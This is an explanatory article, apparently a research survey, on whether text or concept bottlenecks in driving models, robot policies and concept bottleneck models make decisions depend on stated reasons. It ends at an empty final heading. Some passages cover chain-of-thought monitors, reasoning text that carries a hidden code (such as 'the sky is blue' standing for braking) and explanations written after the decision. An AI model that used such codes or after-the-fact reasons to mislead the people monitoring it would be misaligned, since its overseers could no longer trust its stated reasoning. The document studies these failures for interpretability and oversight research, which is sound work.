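# Do language bottlenecks between perception and action force decisions through stated reasons?

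## What a language bottleneck is and what it would have to guarantee

A language bottleneck is a stage between a machine's input and its action where the system writes text that the action is meant to depend on. Engineers build them into driving models, robots and software agents. People can read the text before the machine acts, and the designers hope that the decision has to be based on the reasons written there.

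A driving model whose cameras pick up brake lights on the vehicle in front might write "slow down, the car ahead is braking" and then output a path, a series of points for the car to pass through over the next few seconds. Most readers would assume that the car slows because of the brake lights, and that a different sentence would have led to a different path. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "double promise" that the stated reason contributes to the manoeuvre and that the thing it names is a relevant cause of the manoeuvre. Writing the reason before the path doesn't guarantee either.

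A policy is the rule a system uses to turn observations into actions, usually by assigning probabilities to possible actions. In many recent driving models, the policy is a large neural network that takes in camera images and language and outputs the vehicle's movements. Researchers call this a vision-language-action model, or VLA, and use the same term for networks that move robots. A model's chain of thought is the text it writes before its answer or action.

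NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one such model. It takes in images from several cameras and a record of the car's recent motion, writes a short reason, and then outputs 64 waypoints a tenth of a second apart. Each item in this sequence can depend on everything before it. NVIDIA's annotators chose driving decisions from a closed list when labelling the training clips. One entry, "lead obstacle following", covers the car that slows for brake lights ahead.

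### What people want to do with the text

The simplest use of a language bottleneck is to read the text that passes through it. *Alpamayo-R1* lists runtime safety checks and human-readable rationales among the advantages of reasoning in words. A monitor could compare the written reason with what is happening on the road and step in before the car moves.

Correction requires a stronger guarantee. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) studies a robot policy that writes a new chain of thought every ten simulation steps, naming the objects in view and the next motion. The network writes this text before it produces any movement, so an operator can replace it. If the robot names the wrong cup, the operator can type in the right one.

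Stated reasons also matter for audits after something has gone wrong. When NVIDIA opened its larger Alpamayo 2 Super model to commercial use in August 2026, The Next Web's *Nvidia opens up Alpamayo 2, a driving model that reasons out loud* pointed out that regulators and courts will want to know why a car did what it did, and that a car able to justify a swerve is easier to certify and defend. NVIDIA presents the model's written trace as an explanation of the reasoning behind the decision.

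An operator who edits the text needs it to control the machine's actions. A sentence can steer a car without recording why the model chose it, so a crash investigator also needs the text to record those reasons.

### Three wirings

X stands for everything the system takes in (images, a record of its own speed, a navigation command), T for the text, and A for the action. Designers can connect them in three ways.

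In a hard bottleneck, the input can affect the action only through the text (X → T → A). In a driving system, one stage processes the road scene and produces a sentence, and a second stage plans the path from that sentence alone. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) built language models on this pattern in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*. The model receives the question and writes out its reasoning, then has to answer from that reasoning without the question. They argue that a model can bypass its own reasoning as long as it still has access to the question.

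In a soft bottleneck, the planner receives both the input and the text, (X, T) → A. It gets the camera images as well as the sentence about the braking car. Alpamayo-R1 works this way, and so does the robot policy in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) draw the same graph for ordinary language models in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, where the prompt and chain of thought together lead to the output. This structure does not determine how much the text affects the action, so training may produce a planner that follows the sentence closely or one that ignores it.

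Finally, the text can be a by-product, T ← X → A, where the road scene produces a sentence and, separately, a path. Manalu and colleagues considered the driving model OmniDrive for their experiments but excluded it because its planning head does not take the written reasoning as input, so editing the text would have been uninformative.

Replacing the text while holding everything else fixed distinguishes by-product text from hard and soft bottlenecks. For example, the sentence could be changed to "speed up, the road is clear" while the brake lights stay in view. If the text is only a by-product, the planned path cannot change. A planner behind a hard bottleneck must change the path if it uses the words at all, because the text is its only input. With a soft bottleneck, the effect can be anywhere between these two, and only a test on the trained model will show how large it is.

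Watching the model without intervening is much less informative. If brake lights cause both a sentence about slowing and a slower path, the two will agree every time, even if neither affects the other. Text and action can therefore be aligned, in the sense that they often agree, under any of the three wirings.

Real systems also mix text with other information. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the part of the Alpamayo models that draws the path as attending to visual features and to the numbers that the network stored while it processed the words of its reasoning. The network computed those numbers with access to the images, so they can hold more information than the words do. NVIDIA likewise describes the path generator of Alpamayo 2 Super as converting the model's "internal representation" into a trajectory. For a hard bottleneck, such a planner would have to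 take in only the words and process them afresh, because cutting its camera feed would still leave it the stored numbers.

### What the Markov condition limits

A hard bottleneck satisfies the Markov condition by construction:

P(A | T, X) = P(A | T)

The scene can affect the action only through the text, so two roads described by the same sentence must produce the same distribution over paths.

The condition puts a ceiling on how much the action can depend on the scene. The measure is mutual information, I(X;Y), the number of bits that knowing X removes from the uncertainty about Y. Suppose the car brakes in half of all scenes. Somebody who cannot see the road is then one bit short of knowing whether it will brake, and if a look at the road settles the matter, the road carries one bit about braking. A model that wrote the same sentence in every scene would have text carrying zero bits about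 anything. For a chain X → T → A,

I(X;A) ≤ min( I(X;T), I(T;A) )

The proof splits the information that scene and text jointly carry about the action in two ways: I(X;A) + I(T;A|X) = I(T;A) + I(X;A|T). The Markov condition makes the last term zero, and I(T;A|X) cannot be negative, so I(X;A) cannot exceed I(T;A). The reverse of a Markov chain is also a Markov chain, so the same steps show that I(X;A) cannot exceed I(X;T).

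A usable path depends on the bend of the lane and the gap to the next car, but the seven words of the example mention neither. A planner that received only those words could slow down, but it could not steer round the bend. The designer has to either make the text longer and more exact or give the planner visual input from the road, and the second option gives up the guarantee.

The inequality limits the amount of information in the text but does not constrain what the text means. Suppose a model writes "the sky is blue" whenever it is about to brake and "the grass is green" whenever it is not. A planner trained alongside it learns the code. The text carries exactly the one bit required and every condition of the theorem holds, but a reader learns nothing about the road. Even a short text has room for much larger codes, since twenty tokens (words or word pieces) from a vocabulary of 50,000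 could in principle carry about 312 bits. Viteri and colleagues acknowledge that in their own design, a powerful enough writer could work out the answer and store it in the text, or hide the whole question there in an unnatural code for the answering stage to unpack. They expect their training method to discourage both.

A measured dependence between text and action also doesn't show that the decision went through the stated reasons. Anwar and colleagues consider a monitor that reads the prompt X and the chain of thought T to predict some property Y of the output, such as whether a piece of code cheats on its tests. They prove that the best such monitor is at most √(2·I(Y;T|X)) more accurate than the best monitor that reads only the prompt, where I(Y;T|X) is the information that T and Y share beyond what X supplies. This shared information is necessary for any gain in accuracy but not sufficient,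 and an explanation composed after the fact shares it too.

### Four conditions

For a decision to be forced through stated reasons, and for the reasons to be worth reading, four separate things have to hold:

1. The text is the only route from the input to the action.
2. The action stage uses the text for its ordinary meaning.
3. The text is true of the scene.
4. The choice was still open when the model began to write.

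A side channel, which is any path from input to action that bypasses the text, breaks the requirement of a single route. Suppose an engineer cuts the camera feed to the planner, the obvious side channel, but leaves in the record of recent speeds. The car has already begun to slow, so the planner continues the slowdown shown in the record. It would plan the same path without the sentence about the car ahead. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained a driving model on such records and navigation data alone, without images or written reasoning, and it planned as well as a model that had all of these inputs.

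Even when the text is the only route from perception to action, a planner may not follow its ordinary meaning. If the word "ahead" almost always went with braking in the training drives, the planner may learn to brake at that word. It would then slow the car even when an operator typed "nothing ahead, keep your speed." Nguyen and colleagues found that one driving model's path responded about equally to a written reason and to the same words in random order.

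A decision can go through a stated reason even when that reason is false. If the model mistakes a red shop sign for brake lights and writes that the car ahead is braking on an empty road, the planner slows down because of that sentence. Such an error does more damage the more closely the planner follows the text. Nguyen and colleagues describe a tradeoff in which a close tie between text and action lets errors in the reasoning affect the driving, while a loose tie protects the car but makes the text unreliable as an explanation.

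The timing of the choice is the hardest of the four to check. Suppose the traffic light is red and the car ahead is also braking, but is too far away to matter. The network settles on braking because of the light, then writes "slow down, the car ahead is braking". The planner receives only this sentence, follows it literally, and slows the car. The sentence is true, and replacing it changes the path, so the model passes an editing test even though the sentence gives the wrong reason for the choice. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to state how the light and the distant car differ. It counts an object as causally active only if removing it from the preceding two seconds would have changed the car's speed, acceleration or heading. The red light meets that test and the distant car does not.

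A language model writes from left to right, and in the example "slow down" comes before the reason for it. The written words about the car ahead therefore cannot have influenced the words "slow down", whatever happened inside the network. The reasons that Manalu and colleagues reproduce from existing driving models often put the decision first too, as in "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk".

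Training data can also encourage a model to decide first and explain later. Song and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the path that the human driver went on to take, asked it to explain the logic behind that path, and used the explanations as training text. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) also extracts the action from the recorded drive first and then infers candidate reasons that fit it. *Alpamayo-R1* is more careful on one point, since its labelling rules allow only causes visible before the decision. These methods don't prove that a finished model works this way, because on the road it has no recorded future to look at, but they do mean that it learned to write reasons from examples in which the action was already known.

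### Why concept bottleneck models are a fair test case

The same question is easier to measure in an older family of systems, concept bottleneck models (CBMs). A CBM first predicts a set of human-named concepts, then predicts its label from those concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) writes this as f(g(x)), where the concept encoder g maps an image to concept values and the label head f maps those values to the answer. One of the paper's models grades arthritis from knee x-rays using ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space. Another identifies a bird's species, out of 200, using 112 attributes such as wing colour. A CBM for the braking car might have "car ahead braking", "light red" and "gap short" as its concepts and "slow down" as its label.

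Such a model is desirable for the reasons already given for text. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) calls a CBM interpretable when a person can trace its output to the activation of meaningful concepts and nothing else. A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can set the bone spur value to "absent" and rerun the label head. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) treats the model's response to such corrections as a working test of whether it uses its concepts properly at all.

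Koh and colleagues contrast the bottleneck with two other designs. One predicts concepts and label side by side, so changing a concept does nothing to the label. The other feeds both concepts and image into the label head, so the image can still influence the label after a concept is changed. In the bottleneck, the label head receives only the concepts, which guarantees the single route by construction. The truth of the predicted concepts can be measured because the training sets come with concept labels. For the birds, however, Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a species the same attributes by majority vote, so those labels describe the species more than the picture. The remaining condition, ordinary meaning, is less secure because CBMs leak, meaning that their concept values carry information beyond what the names convey, and the label head can use it.

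The main difference is that concepts are a fixed list of numbers and text is open-ended. The 112 bird attributes were chosen in advance, and a model with no concept for a fallen tree cannot report one, whereas a driving model that writes text can describe anything it has words for. Free text has no complete set of correct answers to check it against, and no list of the features the planner may use. But a concept score can be any value between 0 and 1, so the label head may respond differently to 0.83 and 0.86, while a written word is either there or not. In a CBM with continuous scores, the error in the final label can also flow back as a gradient, a signal for adjusting the network's weights, and reshape the concept scores. Sampled words block that signal, which is why Viteri and colleagues had to train their text bottleneck with reinforcement learning.

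## How concept bottleneck models carry information their concepts do not name

To build a concept bottleneck model, Koh and colleagues start from an ordinary image classifier. They resize one of its layers to have one unit per concept, and train each unit to match its concept label. The layers up to and including this one form the encoder g, and the layers after it form the head f. In the bird model, the head is a single linear layer. For each species, it multiplies each concept score by a weight and adds up the results, then picks the species with the highest total.

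### Independent, sequential and joint training

Training uses a concept loss L_c, which measures how far the encoder's scores are from the concept labels, and a label loss L_y, which measures how far the species prediction is from the true species.

With independent training, the encoder learns to predict concepts from images while the head learns to predict species from the true concept labels. The head receives the encoder's output for the first time when the finished model runs. Sequential training starts with the same encoder, but the head then learns from the encoder's predicted scores, errors included. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise a weighted sum:

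λ · L_c(g(x), c) + L_y(f(g(x)), y)

In joint training, λ sets how much weight the concepts get. As λ approaches 0, the model becomes an ordinary classifier whose units need not match any concept. As λ grows large, joint training approaches sequential training.

For the bird photographs, Koh and colleagues chose λ = 0.01. Their joint models misidentified the species in 19.9% of test photographs, compared with 24.3% for sequential models, 24.0% for independent models and 17.5% for an ordinary classifier. The joint models were only slightly better at predicting the concepts, with an error rate of 3.1% compared with 3.4% for the sequential and independent models. Koh and colleagues attributed the gain in species accuracy to the joint model's ability to modify its concepts.

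### Why joint training puts label information into the scores

Suppose two equally common species have the same entry for every concept on the list. A head that uses only the true concept labels can then only guess between them, which gives a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, per image.

Now suppose the encoder scores "has wings" at 0.9 for one species and 0.8 for the other. Anyone reading the scores will see a bird with wings both times. But the head can learn that 0.9 goes with the first species and 0.8 with the second, and with large enough weights its loss falls almost to zero. Lowering a correct score from 0.9 to 0.8 raises the concept loss from −ln 0.9 = 0.105 to −ln 0.8 = 0.223, which adds about 0.001 to the total loss at λ = 0.01. Even at λ = 1 it adds only 0.12, much less than the 0.69 drop in the head's loss.

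Training minimises the total loss, which pushes the encoder towards such a code without anyone designing it. The code also interferes with corrections. A birdwatcher who sets "has wings" to exactly 1 makes the concept more accurate but erases the information that separated the two species.

### The first evidence

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested whether a concept score carries extra information by shrinking the bottleneck to one concept. For each of Koh and colleagues' ten concepts, they trained a joint model to grade arthritis from knee x-rays using that concept alone, and compared it with an "oracle", a predictor that received the concept's true value. The oracle's error on the grade ranged from 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept, while the joint models' error ranged from 0.44 to 0.50. The joint models' concept scores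 predicted the grade better than the true values did, so they must have carried other information about the x-ray.

They also drew saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output. The map for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and the map for "leg colour" missed the leg. A follow-up, *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023), reports that models could predict an attribute of a bird's part, such as bill length, without needing that part to be visible.

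The saliency maps looked the same for independent models, whose encoders are trained without the label loss, so joint training cannot be the whole explanation. Another possible explanation is that every photograph of a species in this dataset is labelled with the same attributes, so an encoder that recognises the species from any part of the bird can get its leg colour right with the legs out of view. Margeloiu and colleagues caution that existing saliency methods may be ill-suited to concept bottlenecks, and the single-concept test is stronger evidence than the maps.

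They concluded that independent training may be the only scheme that delivers the promised benefits of concept bottleneck models. They also expected little leakage from sequential models, since training does not reward their encoders for learning the label, and described these models' errors as similar to the oracle's. But on all ten concepts, the sequential model's published error was equal to the oracle's or slightly lower.

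### Leakage without joint training

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that sequential models also leak, using concepts chosen to be useless for the task. The task was to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. The only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", and the researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images, so the correct label for both concepts was always "no". They trained the encoder on these labels, froze it, and then trained a head to predict odd or even from the encoder's two scores. Odd and even digits were equally common, so guessing would have been right half the time, but the head was right 69% of the time.

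The encoder gives every image a low score, but some scores are lower than others. A concept score depends on how far an image lies from the encoder's boundary between "yes" and "no", so it also records the image's position along the direction that crosses the boundary. Both scores correlated with position along the direction in which the digit images vary most (−0.72 and −0.67). That position alone is enough to tell odd digits from even ones 86% of the time.

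Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) give a simpler example in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, with four clusters of points at heights −2, −1, 1 and 2. The concept is "in the upper half", and the labels, from lowest to highest, are no, yes, no and yes. The concept doesn't help predict the label, because each half contains both labels equally. However, the encoder's score rises smoothly with height, so each cluster tends to get its own range of scores, which the head can use to predict the label. The head reached 86% accuracy from the raw scores and 50% once the researchers rounded them to yes or no. When they repeated the digit test with 3 and 4 as the missing digits, accuracy was 67% from raw scores and 51% from rounded ones.

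How much information the concepts do not name passes through the bottleneck depends partly on engineering choices unrelated to what the concepts mean. On an artificial dataset where the true concepts predicted the label with 74.5% accuracy, Mahinpei and colleagues obtained 95.9% from the encoder's scores. When they mapped the same scores to the range from 0 to 1, accuracy fell to 89.5%. Neither figure measures how relevant the concepts are.

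The mechanism needs only continuous numbers and a next stage that learns from them, so it could also work through the numbers a driving model stores internally for the words it writes.

### Two remedies that failed

If the list lacks a concept the task needs, the obvious repair is a spare unit with no concept label, which training can fill with whatever is missing. Mahinpei and colleagues tried this on a toy problem with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the label is "yes" if at least two of them are true. Given only two of the concepts, an honest model cannot do well. The two agree half the time and settle the label, and otherwise the answer is a coin toss, which makes 75% the highest possible accuracy. A joint model with only those two concepts exceeded 90%. Each of its two scores also predicted the missing third concept with an AUC of about 0.75. (AUC is the chance that a random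 positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 means no information.)

Adding the spare unit didn't solve the problem. Across repeated runs, it predicted the missing concept with an AUC of 0.4 ± 0.4, so it did not reliably learn to represent that concept. The two labelled units still carried information about the missing concept, with AUCs of about 0.68 and 0.69. This happens because the loss function rewards the model for getting the missing information to the head, regardless of which unit carries it.

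The other remedy was concept whitening, which gives each concept its own axis in the network's internal space and removes the correlations between axes. Mahinpei and colleagues trained such a model to say whether a digit is below 4, with axes for "is a 1" and "is a 2" but none for "is a 3". The model passed the method's own purity checks, yet they could still predict any of the three concepts from any axis.

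One reason is that the checks reduce each axis to a single number, while the head receives the much richer pattern behind it. The other is that uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. If u is distributed symmetrically around zero, then u and u² have zero correlation, although u determines u². Mahinpei and colleagues recommend penalising mutual information between concepts instead, where the concepts are in fact independent, and involving experts in choosing the concepts.

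### Four causes

Parisini and colleagues showed leakage in a task small enough to plot. The task has two yes-or-no concepts, and the label is y = c₁ OR c₂. Leakage can be seen in the examples with c₁ = 0 and c₂ = 1, where the first concept is absent but the label is "yes". If the score for c₁ reflected only the first concept, it would look the same for these examples as for those in which both concepts are absent.

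In a model trained independently, the scores for c₁ cluster near 0 and 1, with a few around 0.5 for uncertain cases. In a joint model with λ = 1, the scores begin to separate by the value of the other concept and by the label. Rounding the scores at 0.5 would hide this change, because the concept accuracy is essentially the same as before. At λ = 0.01, the scores are distributed more like the label than like c₁, so the unit named for c₁ mostly encodes the label.

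Parisini and colleagues then developed measures of leakage and used them to look for its causes. The most direct cause is weak concept supervision, meaning a low λ. Raising λ reduced leakage in their experiments, but in models with continuous concept scores, leakage leveled off above zero. When λ exceeded about 10, the models often learned the label poorly.

An incomplete list of concepts made the problem worse in 14 of the 15 kinds of model compared. The paper's example is a system that recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy. Whether the cancer has spread matters for the treatment, but no biopsy concept records it, so training favours an encoder that encodes any clue about the spread in the scores for another concept, such as tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

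The head can also be too simple for the task. A linear layer can only add up weighted scores. That is enough for the OR rule above, but not for a rule such as "exactly one of the two concepts is present", where each concept counts for or against the label depending on whether the other is present. During training, the encoder compensates by building part of the rule into the scores. Parisini and colleagues found more leakage in seven of nine kinds of model when the head didn't fit the task, and strong concept supervision generally didn't make up for the poor fit. This is a problem for designers, who often choose linear heads because people can read the weights.

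Finally, the concept scores may be able to carry more information than the concepts require. A yes-or-no concept needs only two values, but a probability can be any number between 0 and 1, and a logit (the score a network converts into a probability) can be any number. Models that passed logits to the head leaked more than models that passed probabilities, and raising λ reduced their leakage less. Concept embedding models go further and give each concept a vector. Parisini and colleagues cite earlier tests on the birds in which removing up to 90% of the concepts left these models' accuracy essentially unchanged.

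### Concepts that a language model names

Concept labels are expensive, so many newer systems do without them. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. A language model lists phrases that should help to recognise each class, such as "long curved bill". A second model that handles both images and text, often OpenAI's CLIP, then scores how well each phrase fits an image. CLIP turns the image and the phrase into vectors, called embeddings, and measures how closely they point in the same direction. A linear head predicts the class from these scores.

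This brings concept bottlenecks closer to the case of written reasons, because the intermediate stage now consists of phrases. The phrases can nevertheless be irrelevant to the result. Write z for the image's embedding, with d numbers, and C for a table with one row per phrase, each row being that phrase's embedding. The concept scores are Cz, and a head with weights W computes

W(Cz) = (WC)z

which is a linear classifier applied directly to the image embedding. Suppose the best such classifier has weights V. If C contains d rows that are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), some W satisfies WC = V exactly. The head in effect undoes the phrases, recovers z and classifies that. Randomly drawn vectors are almost certain to be independent, so d random phrases can serve as well as d meaningful ones. Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, state the general version: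 if the classes are linearly separable in the embedding space, they very probably remain so after projection onto random concept vectors, once the number of vectors is of the order of d.

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, demonstrated this with linear models on 100 image classes. The models exceeded 85% accuracy when their concepts were strings of random letters, and also when they were terms from Roman law. Tapli and colleagues propose adding a non-linear layer to the concept encoder so that the two stages can no longer merge into one matrix, and argue that this forces predictions through the concepts. The layer does prevent the merging, but the encoder in the odd-or-even experiment was also non-linear, and its scores still leaked information.

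Fewer than d phrases may be enough to preserve the d numbers that make up a network's internal activity. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) considers a network where those numbers vary in only m directions, with m much smaller than d. If those directions form a flat subspace, m random projections are enough to reconstruct the original activity exactly, even after a reversible squashing of the scores. Real networks fit this description only approximately, but Mahinpei and colleagues had already seen the same tendency in 784-pixel digit images, using concepts defined by random cuts through the space of images. A head told odd digits from even ones with 59% accuracy using one such concept, 83% using ten and 92% using a hundred. With yes-or-no values instead of scores, accuracy with a hundred concepts was 78%.

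### When random words match meaningful ones

*Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared attributes written by GPT-3 with random strings of one to five English words on the bird photographs. With 512 phrases, equal to the length of the CLIP embedding, the two did equally well. Halving the number made little difference, but at 64 the random words did far worse. The researchers also tried sets of similar phrases, such as "red wings" and "yellow wings". These did worse than random words when there were many phrases and better when there were few. Similar phrases point in similar directions and so preserve less of the image. This is a disadvantage when there are many phrases, because the head could otherwise recover everything, but with only a few it helps that the phrases are about birds.

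Wang and Paschke ran the comparison on six datasets, again with embeddings of 512 numbers. The table gives accuracy in percent for random dictionary phrases, for phrases from a language model, and for a linear classifier that uses the image embedding directly.

| Dataset | Number of phrases | Random phrases | Language model's phrases | Image embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects and animals) | 60 | 89.20 | 90.93 | 94.59 |
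| CIFAR-100 (the same, 100 classes) | 200 | 68.50 | 70.98 | 77.53 |
| UCF101 (human actions) | 202 | 79.15 | 84.62 | 95.00 |
| CUB (bird species) | 400 | 52.23 | 65.13 | 71.68 |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 400 | 68.78 | 69.86 | 75.25 |
| ImageNet-1K (1,000 classes) | 1,000 | 72.82 | 72.86 | 73.03 |

On ImageNet-1K, where there are more phrases than dimensions, the phrases' meaning made no measurable difference to accuracy. On the bird dataset, it raised accuracy by 13 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with Yan and colleagues' finding that even 256 random phrases reduced accuracy only slightly. Different training procedures may explain the discrepancy. The theorem guarantees that a suitable head exists, but not that training will find it, and Wang and Paschke's training set had only about 24 photographs per species.

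Their own remedy is to use only a few phrases at each step. They arrange the classes in a tree, so the model might first separate animals from vehicles, then use a different small set of phrases to tell the animals apart. On CIFAR-10, with 60 phrases in all, this model reached 91.6% accuracy with meaningful phrases and 76.5% with random ones. Whether the phrases were meaningful mattered much more than in the flat model, and accuracy was no lower.

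Random words can also match the accuracy of good descriptions in classifiers that have no trained head to compensate for them. *Waffling around for Performance* (2023) examines classifiers that compare an image with each class name combined with several descriptors. One experiment gave every class the same small set of descriptors, drawn at random from those a language model had written for the dataset. Accuracy stayed close to that of the classifier with the proper descriptors. Descriptors shared by every class cannot distinguish the classes, so the paper attributes the gains from descriptors largely to averaging over several wordings of the prompt.

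Even when a phrase is relevant, its score may not reflect what is in the picture. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) found that CLIP often scored images without a concept higher than images that contained it, with failure rates of 40–50%. Debole and colleagues tested three designs that rely on models like CLIP and found that many correct labels came from low-quality concepts. Label accuracy and concept quality were not strongly correlated, so designers cannot use label accuracy to check concept quality.

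*VLG-CBM* (2024) tries to address both problems. It uses an object detector to check which concepts are visible in the training images, and it limits how many concepts the head may use for each class, which should leave too few scores to reconstruct the image. But *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) describes a test that replaced every concept name in this system with a nonsense phrase such as "bird pizza". The system could still identify birds correctly from one or two concepts, because the annotation process assigned each concept to particular classes before the detector looked for it. A nonsense phrase assigned to one species could therefore serve as its label, and limiting the number of concepts doesn't help when a single concept is enough to identify the species.

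## How leakage is measured

Accuracy is a poor guide to leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two joint models on 3dshapes, a set of computer-generated pictures of coloured solids, with concept weights λ of 0.1 and 0.01. Both predicted essentially every concept and label correctly. When the label heads received the true concept values instead of the predicted scores, the λ = 0.1 model stayed as accurate as before, but the λ = 0.01 model got two thirds of its labels wrong. Its predicted scores had rounded to the true values, so its label head must have been using information in the scores that rounding removes.

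Several research groups have proposed measures of leakage. These measures use different baselines, so a model can score the maximum on one and zero on another.

### A worked example

Take the OR task again, with two concepts that are each present half the time, independently of one another, and the label y = c₁ OR c₂. The label is "yes" three times in four. Its entropy H(y), the number of bits of uncertainty about it, is

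H(y) = −¾ log₂ ¾ − ¼ log₂ ¼ = 0.811 bits

Knowing the true value of c₁ removes part of this uncertainty. If c₁ is present, the label is certainly "yes". If c₁ is absent, which happens half the time, the label depends on c₂ and a full bit of uncertainty remains. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.5 bits, so I(c₁;y) = 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits.

Now suppose the encoder leaks. It scores the first concept at 0.9 when that concept is present. When it is absent, the score is 0.3 if the second concept is present and 0.1 if it isn't. The second concept's score is always correct, and is exactly 0 or 1. Rounding the first score at 0.5 always gives the right answer about whether the first concept is present, but the unrounded score also determines the label, which is "no" when the score is 0.1 and "yes" otherwise.

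Parisini and colleagues' concepts-task leakage score compares what the predicted concept ĉᵢ tells about the label with what the true concept tells about it:

CTLᵢ = max( 0, [ I(ĉᵢ;y) − I(cᵢ;y) ] / H(y) )

For the first concept this is (0.811 − 0.311) / 0.811 = 0.616. For the second it is zero, and the model's overall score is the average, 0.308. The difference can also be negative, when the encoder has learned a concept so badly that its score predicts the label less well than the concept's true value would, and the formula counts that as zero leakage.

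Their interconcept leakage score does the same for pairs of concepts:

ICLᵢⱼ = max( 0, I(ĉᵢ;ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ;cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)) )

The true concepts in the example are independent, so the second term is zero. The first score takes three values with probabilities ½, ¼ and ¼, so its entropy is 1.5 bits. Half the time it reveals the second concept, so the two scores share 0.5 bits, and the interconcept leakage is 0.5 / √(1.5 × 1) = 0.41.

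Because these leakage scores consider only one or two concepts at a time, they can miss information encoded across several. Suppose the label also depends on whether a bird's tail is forked, which no listed concept records. An encoder could slightly raise the first concept's score when the background is bright, and the second's when the background is bright or the tail is forked, but not both. If half the pictures have bright backgrounds and half show forked tails, independently, both leakage scores stay at zero, even though comparing the two increases shows exactly whether the tail is forked.

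### Other baselines

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, take all the concepts together. They measure how much the predicted scores add for somebody who already knows every true concept:

I(y;ĉ|c) = H(y|c) − H(y|ĉ,c)

This would detect the code for the forked tail. In the OR example, the measure is exactly zero because the two true concepts already determine the label, so no score can add information about it. The leak can still cause errors there. If the head uses only the first score and answers "yes" above 0.2, a user who correctly marks the first concept as absent changes the score from 0.3 to 0, which turns a correct "yes" into a wrong "no". The measure detects information that is missing from the whole concept list, but not information that has moved from one listed concept to another.

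Surplus accuracy is easier to explain to a user. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) defines leakage as the model's accuracy minus the accuracy of the best possible predictor that sees the true concepts, or zero if the difference is negative. By this definition, the joint model in Mahinpei and colleagues' toy problem with a missing concept had a surplus of more than 15 points. In the OR example, the best predictor is always right, so the surplus is always zero. The measure also misses leakage that only makes up for mistakes. If a model loses ten points to wrong concepts and regains eight through leakage, it is still less accurate than the best predictor, so its measured leakage is zero.

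Kalampalikis and colleagues make an exception for models with a side channel, because these models can legitimately exceed what the concepts allow. Espinosa Zarlenga counts information that reaches the label through a side channel as leakage. The same model can therefore count as leaking under one definition but not the other.

The LEAK score of Debole and colleagues measures label information in concepts that should have little of it. They sort the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first. They then train two linear classifiers to predict the label, one from the true values and the other from the model's predicted scores, using the first concept alone, then the first two, and so on. At each step they record how much higher the second classifier scores on F1, an accuracy measure that balances false alarms against misses. They average these differences,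 counting negative ones as zero, and rescale the result so that the maximum is 1.

In the OR example, both concepts correlate equally with the label, so the order in which they are added is arbitrary. If the leaky concept comes first, its score predicts the label perfectly but its true value does not. Once both concepts are included, the classifier using scores and the one using true values perform equally well. The leak has then provided all the possible improvement over the true values, so LEAK is 1. If the concept that doesn't leak comes first, the classifiers perform equally well at both steps, so LEAK is 0. In a real sample, chance would determine which value a researcher reported. More generally, LEAK can detect a leak only while the true values of the concepts included so far leave room for better prediction.

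### The choice of "true" concepts

All these measures need true concept values, and the bird photographs have two sets of labels that could supply them. In the original set, a single annotator labelled each picture separately, while Koh and colleagues' set uses majority votes. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that the two sets agree on only about 82% of picture-concept pairs.

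The measured leakage depends heavily on the choice of baseline. When Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the per-picture labels alone, the best identified 37.5% of species. The majority-vote labels form a unique pattern for each species, so a lookup table gets 100%. A joint model they trained on the majority-vote labels reached 72.6%, which is 35 points above the first baseline and would suggest a lot of leakage, but 27 points below the second, which would suggest none. They treat 37% as a rough reference rather than a strict limit, because the annotators made mistakes and a photograph can show gradations that a yes-or-no label omits.

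Concepts-task leakage has the same weakness. If an encoder inferred leg colour from the species and its scores matched the majority-vote labels exactly, I(ĉᵢ;y) would equal I(cᵢ;y) and the leakage would be zero, even for pictures that show no legs. Saralajew and colleagues found signs of this kind of inference in a model that computes each score from a small patch of the picture. After training on majority-vote labels, the patch used for a head concept was close to the head 80% of the time. The patch used for a body concept was close to the body only 18% of the time, and the model often used the head instead.

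### Do the scores predict what happens under intervention?

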